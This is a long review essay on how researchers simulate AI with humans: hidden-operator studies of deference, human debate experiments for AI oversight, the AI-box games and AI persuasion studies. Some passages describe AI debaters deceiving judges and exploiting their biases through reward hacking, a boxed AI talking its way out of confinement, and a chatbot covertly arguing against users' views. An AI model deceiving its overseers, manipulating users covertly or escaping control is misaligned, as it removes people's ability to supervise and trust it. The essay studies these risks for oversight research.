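People may yield more readily to a person they believe is a chatbot. In *Whom Do We Trust?*, Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023) asked 48 people 20 multiple-choice questions about surviving in the wilderness, such as how to tell whether a plant is safe to eat. An experimenter asked the questions through a messaging app, posing as a chatbot called COCCO for half of the participants and as a human researcher called Hugo for the rest. On up to ten questions, the experimenter challenged the participant's answer, whether or not it was right, and let them change it.

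Participants changed their answer after 63.7 percent of COCCO's challenges and 31 percent of Hugo's. When the challenge came without a hint, the figures were 50 percent for COCCO and 12.8 percent for Hugo. These no-hint figures are the study's best measure of deference, because participants had no argument to weigh, only the disagreement itself. Participants also argued more with Hugo, sending him 75 messages justifying their answers, compared with 4 to COCCO.

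Both assistants followed the same script but behaved slightly differently. COCCO usually replied in about 2 seconds and Hugo in about 12. Hugo varied his wording and made typing mistakes, while COCCO used stock phrases and announced its hints. A fast, flat challenge may sound like a correction from a system that has the answer, whereas a slower, chattier challenge may sound like an invitation to discuss it. Giving COCCO the same delay and wording as Hugo would have tested this.

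Participants may also have understood the study differently depending on whether they worked with Hugo or COCCO. Hugo's profile described him as a member of the research team, so people might have taken his challenges as a test of whether they would stand their ground. People with COCCO might have thought the researchers wanted them to use the chatbot. Amiot and colleagues reject the second explanation because participants who followed COCCO more often thought they had done worse. But someone can take advice to please a researcher and still think it is bad. The closing questionnaire did not ask whether participants believed COCCO was a program, so it is also unknown how many doubted it.

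The questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in deference. Participants rated the two assistants almost equally helpful, at 6.67 and 6.75 out of 10, and their ratings of how much the assistant had influenced them did not differ significantly. Yet one group had changed its answers twice as often. Researchers who measure deference only by asking participants about it could easily conclude that the label makes no difference.

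In a study with the opposite deception, trust ratings were higher for the supposed human. Elson, Derrick and Merino (2021), in *An Empirical Study Exploring Difference in Trust*, had 48 students rank items by how useful they would be to someone stranded in a desert or on a reef. The students had help from a working chatbot, which the researchers introduced as a human survival expert. To give the students a reason to care about the advice, the researchers also told them, falsely, that they would lose their course credit if they got less than 75 percent of the ranking right.

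Only 14 students believed their partner was human, while 34 thought it was a chatbot. After the second task, the 14 gave their partner an average trust score of 4.14, compared with 3.60 from the others. The difference after the first task was smaller and not statistically significant.

The researchers did not assign the beliefs, so this does not show that people trust a partner more because they think it is human. Eleven of those who recognised the chatbot mentioned having to phrase their questions in a particular way, while six who thought it was human mentioned its knowledge. A student whose questions the chatbot happened to understand would have had good reason both to trust it and to think it was a person. The trust scale also included items on deceptiveness and suspicion. Students who realised that their "human expert" was a chatbot knew they had been lied to, and could reasonably give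 it a low score even if its advice was excellent.

The two survival studies don't necessarily conflict, because people may describe a human partner as more trustworthy and still change their answers more often for a machine. The label's effect also seems to depend on the outcome measured, since the German students in the experiment on closeness felt closer to a language model when they thought its replies came from a person. So researchers cannot assume that participants who see through a cover story always bias the results in the same direction.

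Whether people believe a machine is operating itself may matter less when they respond mainly to what it physically does. *Only Trust a Hidden Wizard* (2024) reports a laboratory study of pedestrians and a simulated driverless car in which the operator was either visible or hidden. Trust, acceptance and crossing behaviour were similar in both cases. The paper advises more care when the operator simulates mistakes, because participants then know a person is behind them. Someone might forgive a driver's mistake but lose confidence in a computer that made the same one, or the reverse.

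### What the operator can hear and say

A simulated system also behaves differently depending on the controls its hidden operator uses. *Users and Wizards in Conversations* tested this with five operators and 25 participants. Each participant talked to a robot head about three ethical dilemmas, for a total of 75 conversations. Participants kept the same operator throughout, but the operator used three different interfaces.

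With the most limited interface, the operator saw video and an automatic transcript of the participant's speech, and mostly pressed buttons for prepared lines. The second interface added live sound but kept the same buttons. With the third, the operator wore a virtual-reality headset and spoke freely, and the robot reproduced the operator's voice and facial expressions.

| | Transcript and buttons | Live sound and buttons | Headset and own voice |
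|---|---|---|---|
| Pause before the robot replied | 6.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.3 s |
| Chance that the robot interrupted | 18% | 14% | 6% |
| Time the participant spent talking | 93 s | 106 s | 123 s |
| Rating of the robot's intelligence | 3.16 | 3.61 | 3.95 |
| Rating of its likeability | 2.88 | 3.55 | 4.04 |

The only systematic difference between the first two columns is whether the operator could hear. The team also varied the robot's face and synthetic voice between conversations, but in random order, so this should not favour either interface. Participants thought the robot was more intelligent, and liked it more, when the operator could hear them, probably in large part because the pauses were shorter. A team that used transcripts in a study of trust might therefore mistake wariness of a machine that takes nearly seven seconds to answer for wariness of advice from AI.

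The headset changed the voice, the face and the choice of words together, so the experiment cannot show which change participants liked. The paper recommends such interfaces partly because they more closely resemble future robots. That seems right about the timing, but a person speaking freely through a robot also brings human warmth and charm, which future robots may not have to the same degree.

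All five operators had some performing experience, such as theatre or stand-up comedy, but only an hour's practice with the controls. They rated the headset the most demanding interface, with a workload score of 4.04, compared with 3.18 for transcripts and 3.09 for live sound. Two interrupted people because they couldn't hear them, and felt rude doing so. Another was more comfortable without the sound, but assumed that participants were not. Five people are too few to tell how operators in general would cope, but enough to show that the easiest interface for the operator is not necessarily the best for the participant.

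### How many participants suspect a person

The headset also made the deception less convincing. When the researchers asked directly, 42 percent of participants said a human might have controlled that version, and more than half of those mentioned the voice. In the team's pilot study with an expert operator, nobody had reported noticing the deception. Participants in the main experiment could compare the human voice with two synthetic ones, which probably made the human voice easier to spot.

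A hidden operator can use a natural voice without being discovered if the cover story accounts for it. Schecter, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Vero*, describe a method for studying teamwork with AI over Zoom. Twenty-three students took turns playing Vero, an AI teammate that appeared on screen as a simple animated shape. They spoke in their own voices and accents with their cameras covered, and switched between five animations to show, for example, that Vero was listening or wanted to speak.

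An introductory video prepared participants for this. It included a clip of Google's chief executive demonstrating an assistant that booked a haircut by telephone and sounded just like a person. It said that Vero had several voices and accents, and that participants would hear one chosen at random. It also said that Vero was highly classified, which explained why they had never heard of it.

Teams of two or three people then worked with Vero on problems such as ranking the equipment they would need to survive on the moon. Afterwards, 91.67 percent of the 168 participants said that Vero was most likely a technology, and 8.33 percent said that it was most likely a human. More participants may have suspected a human, because the question asked only for the most likely answer. Someone who thought there was a 40 percent chance of a human operator would still have answered "technology". Participants'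 attitudes to technology did not predict what they believed, but only about 14 people thought Vero was a human, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

The reasons people gave are less encouraging for research on advanced AI. About a quarter said Vero resembled technology they already knew, such as Siri or Google. Others mentioned its limited knowledge or generic answers. The operators' script contributed to this impression with lines such as "That is not in my database." Some teams ignored Vero, and one operator described a team as "pretty hostile".

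So participants accepted that Vero was a machine, but many thought it was little better than the ones they had at home. That would defeat the purpose of a study about AI more capable than people. The team ran the sessions before ChatGPT appeared, and participants today would probably compare Vero with a much better system than the ones people had at home then.

Suspicion can also depend on small details. In *Considerations for Minimizing Data Collection Biases for Eliciting Natural Behavior* (2023), researchers controlling a robot tried to disguise their mouse clicks and key presses by adding random ones, but pilot participants still realized that a person might be in control. The team then built a silent rubber remote control that fit in the operator's pocket, and the operator stared at a phone or wandered about looking busy. After that, no participant suspected the set-up. Suspicion rates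 range from zero to 42 percent, so each team has to measure its own rate rather than rely on another team's figure.

### Operator error and training

Operators also make mistakes, but researchers have rarely measured them. Only 3.7 percent of the robot experiments in Riek's review reported measuring operator error, and only 5.4 percent reported training the operator. The review stops at 2011, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable count for later years. Maure and Bruno (2025) write that many applications of socially assistive robots still depend on hidden operators. The workshop *Unpacking Lived Experiences of Wizards of Oz* describes operators' effects on results as under-explored.

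Some evidence suggests that these effects are real. In *Managing Consistency in Wizard of Oz Studies*, Schlögl, Doherty and Luz analysed three studies and found that operators' behaviour could vary significantly, which may have affected participants' experience. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024) reports interviews with researchers about the difficulties they had running such studies. One said that there had been no specific training, only some pilot sessions. Another described getting better at imitating a real system and adding occasional mistakes. Such practice makes the operator more convincing, but it also means that the last participants use a system that behaves differently from the one the first participants used.

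Operator errors are especially harmful in research on overtrust, because researchers need to know how reliable the machine was. Suppose a robot's script gives good advice 90 times out of 100, but the operator presses the wrong button one time in ten, which always produces bad advice. The robot then gives good advice only 81 times out of 100. If participants follow its advice 85 times, they seem to rely on it slightly too little if one assumes the script's 90 percent reliability, when they actually rely on it slightly too much.

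Some recent papers do report errors. *Too good to be true* (2024), a study of how people respond to gifts from a robot, trained its operator in a pilot and gave him a detailed script. If he made a mistake, the team either did not record that participant's data or added a comment to it. Noting mistakes is good practice, but excluding participants because of them is as risky as excluding suspicious participants. An operator is most likely to make a mistake when someone does something unexpected, such as arguing with the robot, so dropping those sessions would make people look more compliant than they were.

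A paper can follow reporting guidelines and still measure the wrong thing. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) uses Riek's guidelines and includes an entry for operator error. For the hands-on study, the entry covers one robot malfunction, after which the researchers repeated the session. This does not show how often the operator made mistakes.

Schecter and colleagues went further and checked whether their 23 operators spoke at similar length, and found no significant differences. But they had only about two observations per operator in each condition, and two people can use the same number of words while one sounds confident and the other hesitant. For a stronger check, someone else who doesn't know what the researchers hope to find could watch a sample of the recordings and count late replies, wrong lines and departures from the script. The same person could also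 play the operator's part again from the recordings, to see how often two people following the same rules chose the same response.

### What researchers have compared so far

The evidence from working systems is mostly about speech, for which the hidden operator was an imperfect substitute. People spoke differently to the physics tutor and to ERICA depending on whether a person or software was running them. People's fear of being judged did not differ significantly between SimSensei's operator and its software. Fear of being judged is closer than speech to what researchers on advanced AI want to study, but the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the operator and the software are equivalent.

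None of these studies makes the same comparison for trust, deference or manipulation. The survival studies and the driverless-car study measured trust or deference, but they compared people with different beliefs about the machine. They did not test whether people with the same beliefs would respond the same way to a hidden operator and a working system. For manipulation, there is not even a comparison between people with different beliefs. The high compliance rates in hidden-operator experiments are therefore evidence about how people respond to those operators, and nobody has yet shown how closely they match the rates for a working system.

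Such a test of deference is now quite easy to design. A language model could play COCCO in half of the sessions and a hidden person in the other half, with the same profile, delays and rules. The researchers would tell every participant that COCCO was a chatbot. They should decide beforehand on the largest difference they would still count as equivalent. If about 60 percent of people defer to either version, the researchers need roughly 410 people in each group, each making one decision, for an 80 percent chance of showing that the two rates are within 10 percentage points of each other. Amiot and colleagues had 24 people in each group, though each person made several decisions.

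Repeating an old experiment in this way would also test how well hidden-operator results last. Suppose people gave way to a hidden operator 64 percent of the time in 2023, and a new team repeats the study and finds 50 percent with a hidden operator and 55 percent with a language model. The original forecast was 9 points too high for the working system. The new hidden-operator result helps to explain the error, since people had become 14 points less willing to give way in the meantime, which was partly offset by the model being 5 points more persuasive than the human operator. Without that result, the team could not tell how much of the error came from using a human operator and how much from the passage of time.

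## Studies in which people openly play the AI

Researchers don't need to hide the operator if participants can know that a person is playing the AI and still do what the study is meant to observe. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argued that this holds for studying whether people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. They proposed experiments with only human participants, some of whom would play AI systems that nobody could yet build, and called this a variant of the Wizard-of-Oz technique without the secrecy.

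Developers train AI partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. If the judges can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, the AI learns to sound plausible. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a remedy in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue about a question in short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Each system learns to win, and one can win only if the other loses.

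Irving and Askell give the example of choosing a holiday. One AI recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that a faster passport service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, the judge chooses Bali. The judge only has to follow an argument that somebody else found, without already knowing anything about passports.

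Debate works only if honesty is the best way to win. A liar should lose if an honest opponent can always point to a flaw that the judge will recognise. But if judges have biases that a liar can exploit, training will produce an AI that exploits them. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would improve the decisions of judges above some level of ability and worsen those of judges below it, though they called this only an intuition. Nobody knew whether most people were above that level, and in 2019 no AI could argue well enough in ordinary language to find out.

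### Choosing a question worth debating

Irving and Askell list nine conditions for a good debate experiment, several of which are hard to meet together. The experimenters must know the true answer, or they can't tell whether the judge found it. The false answer must be plausible, or the honest debater will win however poor the judge is. The debaters must know more than the judge, since otherwise the judge could answer the question without them. The judge must also be able to check some of what the debaters say, so a debate can't settle how a coin landed if only the debaters saw it.

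The debaters must also hide the signs that give human liars away, such as their tone of voice, where they look, or the extra time they need to make something up. A judge who relied on these signs might do very well in the experiment and then fail with an AI, which may be able to write a lie as fast as the truth. Unlike the hidden operators in earlier sections, the debaters do not have to conceal that they are human, only some of the ways humans behave.

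Irving and Askell built a simple game to try this out. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them has to lie about which it is. The judge can't see the photograph, only the rectangles the debaters draw on it. At the end, each debater may reveal a single pixel, which is the only evidence in the game that can't be faked.

In one example, the photograph shows a puppy. The honest debater draws a rectangle around a long, floppy ear. The liar marks part of the same ear and calls it a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater replies that a pointed ear there would have part of a head beside it, but there is only brick. The liar says that the animal is looking out from behind the bricks. The honest debater answers that there would then be an edge inside a small rectangle, but the whole rectangle is one colour. The liar gives up because each reply has committed them to a claim about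 a smaller area, and checking a single pixel could now disprove the last claim.

The honest player won most of the informal games, but Irving and Askell did not trust this result. A judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. An honest player can describe what is there, but a human liar has to invent a consistent picture in that time. An AI might do that easily, so a high win rate for honest people would be weak evidence that honest machines would also win. Irving and Askell were therefore wary of running the game as a full experiment without help from social scientists.

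They also tried debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. One debate was about whether two classes of computing problem, P and BPP, are probably equal. To hide signs of lying, the debaters wrote most of the debate without involving the judge, and other laypeople read the transcript afterwards. Even the layperson who was present believed the liar, because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected this simple misunderstanding.

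In a second debate, about how fast quantum computers could solve a type of logic problem, a judge asked questions throughout. That judge and everyone who later read the transcript identified the honest debater. Two debates on different questions can't show that the judge's participation made the difference, but the first shows how an honest expert can lose for reasons unrelated to the strength of the argument. Letting the judge question the debaters directly also has a drawback, because it gives the judge more chances to notice who hesitates.

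### What went wrong when people argued freely

OpenAI continued these experiments in the second half of 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues used short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject by asking their own.

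The team responded by making debaters choose one disputed claim and argue only about that, then about a disputed claim within it, and so on until the judge had a very narrow question to decide. Liars then exploited ambiguity, claiming to have meant whatever suited them at the time. To stop this, the team let debaters put the same question to several copies of their opponent that could not communicate with one another, so that contradictions between the copies would expose a liar.

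A program can easily be copied but a person can't, so Barnes and colleagues had to approximate copying a debater, for example by using teams of two. The cross-examination rule suits an AI, but a human stand-in can't properly follow it. Earlier sections described the opposite problem, in which a hidden operator has abilities that a future AI may lack, such as understanding a scene on video.

A liar could still present an argument so large that the honest debater knew it contained a mistake but couldn't find it. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and describes it as an obstacle for debates between AIs. People debating a question about ice cubes had found a problem that researchers designing AI debates are still working on. This is a modest success for open role play, although the finding is about how debates can fail rather than how often they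 will.

### Testing judges against a baseline

The first larger experiments found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 experienced writers to argue for right or wrong answers to questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Another 194 people then had 90 seconds to choose between two answers, with the text available to them. Some also saw short excerpts the writers had picked, and some saw both the excerpts and the arguments.

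For about half of the questions, the wrong answer had misled hurried readers, and careful readers had judged it the best alternative. On these, judges were right 68.0 percent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 percent with the excerpts and 71.7 percent with the excerpts and arguments. The excerpts helped, but adding the arguments did not. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had decided to ignore the arguments, some after being misled.

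Neither writer in that study could answer the other, so perhaps it was not really a debate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. They chose the 16 best judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges with only the story and excerpts were right 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 72.2 percent for those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

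Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with the same kind of story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them students on New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story that the software had verified, but could question the debaters and decide when to stop. Liars often took longer to write, so the software held back each speech until both debaters were ready, which addressed Irving and Askell's concern about slowness.

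Judges stated how probable they thought each answer was, and received a score of

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability they gave the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who continued twice and then gave the correct answer 80 percent would score about −0.42. One who gave it only 20 percent would score −2.42. Confident mistakes are therefore expensive, while each extra round costs a little. A judge who said 50 percent at the start and left would score −1.

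The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so judges with a single human adviser would have scored higher by guessing without questioning the adviser. Advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40 percent of the time.

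The experiment was not fully controlled. The team started collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop the consultancies until June, and the mix of participants changed over those months. The difference in accuracy was also only just significant (*p* = 0.04).

This result is compatible with the earlier ones because the studies covered different situations. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help people who already have the evidence in front of them, while Michael and colleagues tested whether a second expert helps people who depend on experts for all their evidence. Supervising a more capable AI will sometimes resemble one situation and sometimes the other. A programmer can run code an AI has written, but someone reading an AI's summary of ten thousand documents can't check the summary against most of them.

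### Did the lessons carry over to AI debaters?

OpenAI stated in *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), a short announcement of Irving and Askell's paper, that lessons from debates between people could transfer to machines. Researchers can now test this by having AI debate. Michael's team had already run some sessions with GPT-4, which showed no benefit from debate. The team attributed this to GPT-4's lack of skill, since it repeated quotations and rarely engaged with its opponent. They predicted from the contrast with human debaters that as AI became better at arguing, judges would do better with debates and worse with single advisers.

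Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction on the same type of story in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They made AI debaters more persuasive by, for instance, having a model write up to 16 versions of an argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. As Michael's team had expected, more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. Human judges saw only strong debaters, and were 88 percent accurate, compared with 60 percent for people who saw just the question and the two answers.

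Later studies moved away from fiction. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views of the disease and half with sceptical ones. It selected the claims using six of the nine conditions from 2019, including plausible wrong answers and no stylistic giveaways. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used an AI, Claude Opus 4.5, that knew more than the judges about ten scientific and technological topics, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever had an established market. It gave the debaters no hidden text.

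| Study | Debaters | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with counter-arguments | People | 72.2% | 74.8% (excerpts, no arguments) |
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% (single adviser) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% (single adviser) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% (single adviser) |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70.1% | 60.0% (single adviser) |
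| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.6% | 48.8% (single adviser) |

Irving and Askell had predicted that relative results, such as one form of debate beating another, would hold up better than absolute ones when AI replaced the human debaters. The results in the table mostly support this prediction. Debate beat a single adviser by 10 percentage points with human debaters, and by about 9 or 10 points in three of the four comparisons with AI debaters. But accuracy after a debate ranged from 58 to 88 percent depending on the questions and judges, so the 84 percent from New York would not have been a reliable forecast of how well people would judge an AI debate about supersonic aircraft.

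The newest result is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. Carro's judges were right 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent afterwards, which fits 38 and then 53 people out of 92. Because they started below 50 percent, they would probably have improved even if the debate had confused them into guessing at random. With so few people, 57.6 percent is also not clearly better than guessing, and the difference between debate and the single adviser could easily be luck. The study is still valuable because it removes the hidden text, the most artificial part of the earlier designs. It suggests debate helps less when the judge can't rely on verified quotations.

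Some lessons from the human games have not carried over to AI debaters so far. In the computer science debates, the judge's questions seemed to prevent a disastrous misunderstanding. But Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy whether or not human judges could question the AI debaters. This is probably because a question about a character's motives is easier to understand than one about the complexity classes P and BPP. Questions from the judge may matter again when AIs debate technical subjects.

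In Michael's study GPT-4 was a worse liar than the humans, although Irving and Askell had feared that human liars would give themselves away in ways that an AI would not. When GPT-4 was the single adviser, judges were right 87 percent of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, and 74 percent if it argued for the right one. Its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest, and it lied so clumsily that judges could often tell which side it was on. An AI without that training, or one that had practised deceiving people, might show no such signs. Researchers therefore have to look for signs of lying in AI debaters as well as human ones.

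Irving and Askell also worried that debate would reinforce judges' prejudices. Rahman's judges showed little sign of this. Their accuracy rose by about 7 points after a debate, both among people with mainstream views and among sceptics. A single adviser, by contrast, lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 percent.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups would judge better than individuals. When they combined people's separate votes, giving more weight to confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it.

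### The wrong comparison and the untested liar

All the positive results in the table use a single adviser who is wrong half the time. Real AI systems are usually right more often than that, so a person who always believes them can do fairly well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, made a more realistic comparison by giving 192 people hard questions on which GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time. They told participants that the model was usually but not always correct. Everyone could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

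Reading both sides helped people when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave them no overall advantage. Nobody rebutted the arguments, so this was not a full debate. The result does show that a method can beat an adviser who lies half the time without beating simple trust in a fairly good AI. If the goal is to get correct answers today, the relevant comparison is between debate and trusting the AI. Someone who fears that a future AI will deceive its supervisors will care most about the cases where it is wrong, which is where reading both sides helped.

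People who play the AI may also be too bad at lying, or too scrupulous, to find the strategies that would defeat a judge. Irving and Askell considered this one of the main risks because it makes debate look safer than it is. Michael's team conceded that its liars might have missed strong strategies or given up too easily. Training lets an AI practise against a judge far more than any student debater can. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which AI debaters were trained with a weaker AI as judge, predicts that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Human judges might have different weaknesses, but there is no good reason to assume that they have none.

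Human-only debates are therefore better at revealing problems than at ruling them out. If a physics student can fool a careful judge about an ice cube, a more capable AI presumably can too, but the AI may also succeed where the student fails.

### The AI-box games

The most famous case of open role play is much weaker evidence than any of these studies. In 2002 Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, played an AI sealed in a computer and tried to persuade another person over text chat to let it out. He published accounts of two games from that year, in March and July. *AI-Box Experiment*, a web page about the games, lists five in all, three of them won by the person playing the AI.

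Those five games were not a random sample, because Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who favoured confining advanced AI and said they could not imagine it persuading them. These people may have been unusually stubborn, or unusually interested in the idea and willing to play along. Even in a random sample, three wins out of five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The players also agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge whether the winning arguments would work outside the game.

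Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". At most, the games are evidence that some people who have resolved to refuse will give in. They can't show how often people would give in, or whether they would do so with a real AI. The gatekeepers knew that nothing would escape if they lost, and the stake in the first two games was $10 or $20.

### When openness is good enough

Openness spares researchers the moral problem of deceiving people, and it also has practical advantages. Researchers don't have to maintain a cover story or exclude participants who suspect the truth. The same people can take part many times, whereas a participant in a Wizard-of-Oz study can normally be fooled only once, because the debriefing reveals the hidden operator. Practice matters a great deal for debate, where researchers want to know what happens when everyone plays well. Michael's 19 participants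 completed 413 sessions and learned the correct answer after each one, which gave both judges and liars a chance to improve.

When a person openly plays the AI, participants know they are not dealing with a machine, and this can change their behaviour considerably. In the wilderness survival quiz described earlier, people changed their answers about twice as often for the supposed chatbot COCCO as for the supposed human Hugo, although the same experimenter wrote for both. A study of deference in which participants knew that COCCO was a person would probably have produced figures closer to Hugo's.

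Debate is partly protected from this problem because the two debaters disagree. A judge who is inclined to believe machines can't believe both of them, so the inclination favors neither side and the judge has to compare what they say. A single adviser has no opponent, and people might defer to a machine in that role more than to a fellow student who they know may be lying. If so, experiments with human players underestimate how badly people do with a single AI adviser, and therefore how much a second AI would help them.

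Researchers could test this by showing judges the existing transcripts of debates and consultancies that Michael's participants wrote. They would tell half of the judges that people wrote the transcripts and deceive the other half by saying that an AI did. If accuracy is the same in both groups, openly using people to play the AI does no harm to this kind of study. If the AI label changes accuracy only for consultancies, researchers can keep using open role play to compare forms of debate, but not to measure how much debate improves on a single adviser.

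It is harder to see how studies of trust, obedience and attachment could work if participants know that a person is playing the AI. Someone who follows a robot through smoke while knowing that a person is steering it is trusting the person. Someone who spares a pleading robot while knowing that a student in the next room is producing its pleas may only be humouring the student. Turvy's users spoke curtly to it even though they knew it was a person, so people keep some habits after full disclosure. But they risked nothing by speaking in short sentences to a pretend machine, whereas people who rely on one in an emergency need some reason to think that it can lead them out.

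## When AI outperforms the person playing it

A person can play a machine that is slower, clumsier or more ignorant than they are, but not one that is more capable. Without help, hidden operators can't reply faster than they can read and type, use facts they don't know, or argue more persuasively than they do at their best. They also can't be perfectly consistent, and *Has Wizard of Oz Testing Passed Its Use By Date?* (2023) notes that two operators may handle the same request differently.

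This ceiling mattered little while researchers wanted to imitate machines that were worse than people at most things. The usual problem was that operators understood too much. Persuasion is a useful example of how this has changed, because researchers can measure it fairly well and AI has recently overtaken people at it. *Artificial Influence* (2023) gave several reasons to expect this. An AI can draft many replies and send the most persuasive, it doesn't get tired, and it has no reputation to protect. But in *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B won only 51.2 percent of its debates against 20 experienced human debaters, so any of them would have been a reasonable stand-in for it.

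### How far human persuaders fall short

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with much stronger human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

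The researchers gave the human side a lot of help. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policies they thought they could argue best and did about eight hours of paid research. The most persuasive could win £1,000. Another group was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers in a persuasion tournament.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control | AI's lead over them |
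|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI shifted opinion by about 13 points. If researchers had forecast this by having an elite debater play the AI, they would have predicted roughly two-thirds of that shift. With an ordinary online worker, they would have predicted only about a third. Both forecasts would have been too low as estimates, though correct as minimums.

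Training did not close the gap. The debaters in the last row spent eight hours with a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

Before coaching, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the groups of people and versions of the AI, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and whether the claims were true seemed to matter little.

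The ceiling in these conversations therefore seems to depend mostly on how much a person can write, rather than on the quality of their arguments. The experiment can't show whether length, speed or the number of claims matters most, because the restriction changed all three. The experiment also prevented people from pasting in text. A hidden operator with a library of long, prepared replies might come much closer to the AI, at least until a participant raised an objection the replies didn't cover.

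Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. After a conversation with an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 6.6 pence. The AI was more than three times as effective, but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers also had to use text chat, where people couldn't see or hear them, so the result might not hold in person.

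Nobody told participants in these studies whether their partner was a person or an AI, so these were not Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which participants are told they are talking to a machine. An explicit label therefore could not favour either side, though some participants presumably guessed from the speed of the replies.

### Why a better persuader may have little covert influence

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a persuasive AI could quietly change its users' views. The study gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot the researchers had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. It did so only when a conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per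 conversation. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is not clearly different from zero, while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the covert persuasion had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant, and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36.

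Part of the explanation is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, although the researchers had chosen a topic that touches on jobs, money and AI. After five weeks, only a third of participants had encountered the topic. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, and the share of participants who had encountered it rose to 60 percent by the end.

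The rarity of the arguments can't explain the whole difference. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives about 0.07 for people who heard the arguments, a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The arguments were also shorter. Sentences naming basic income typically totaled 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

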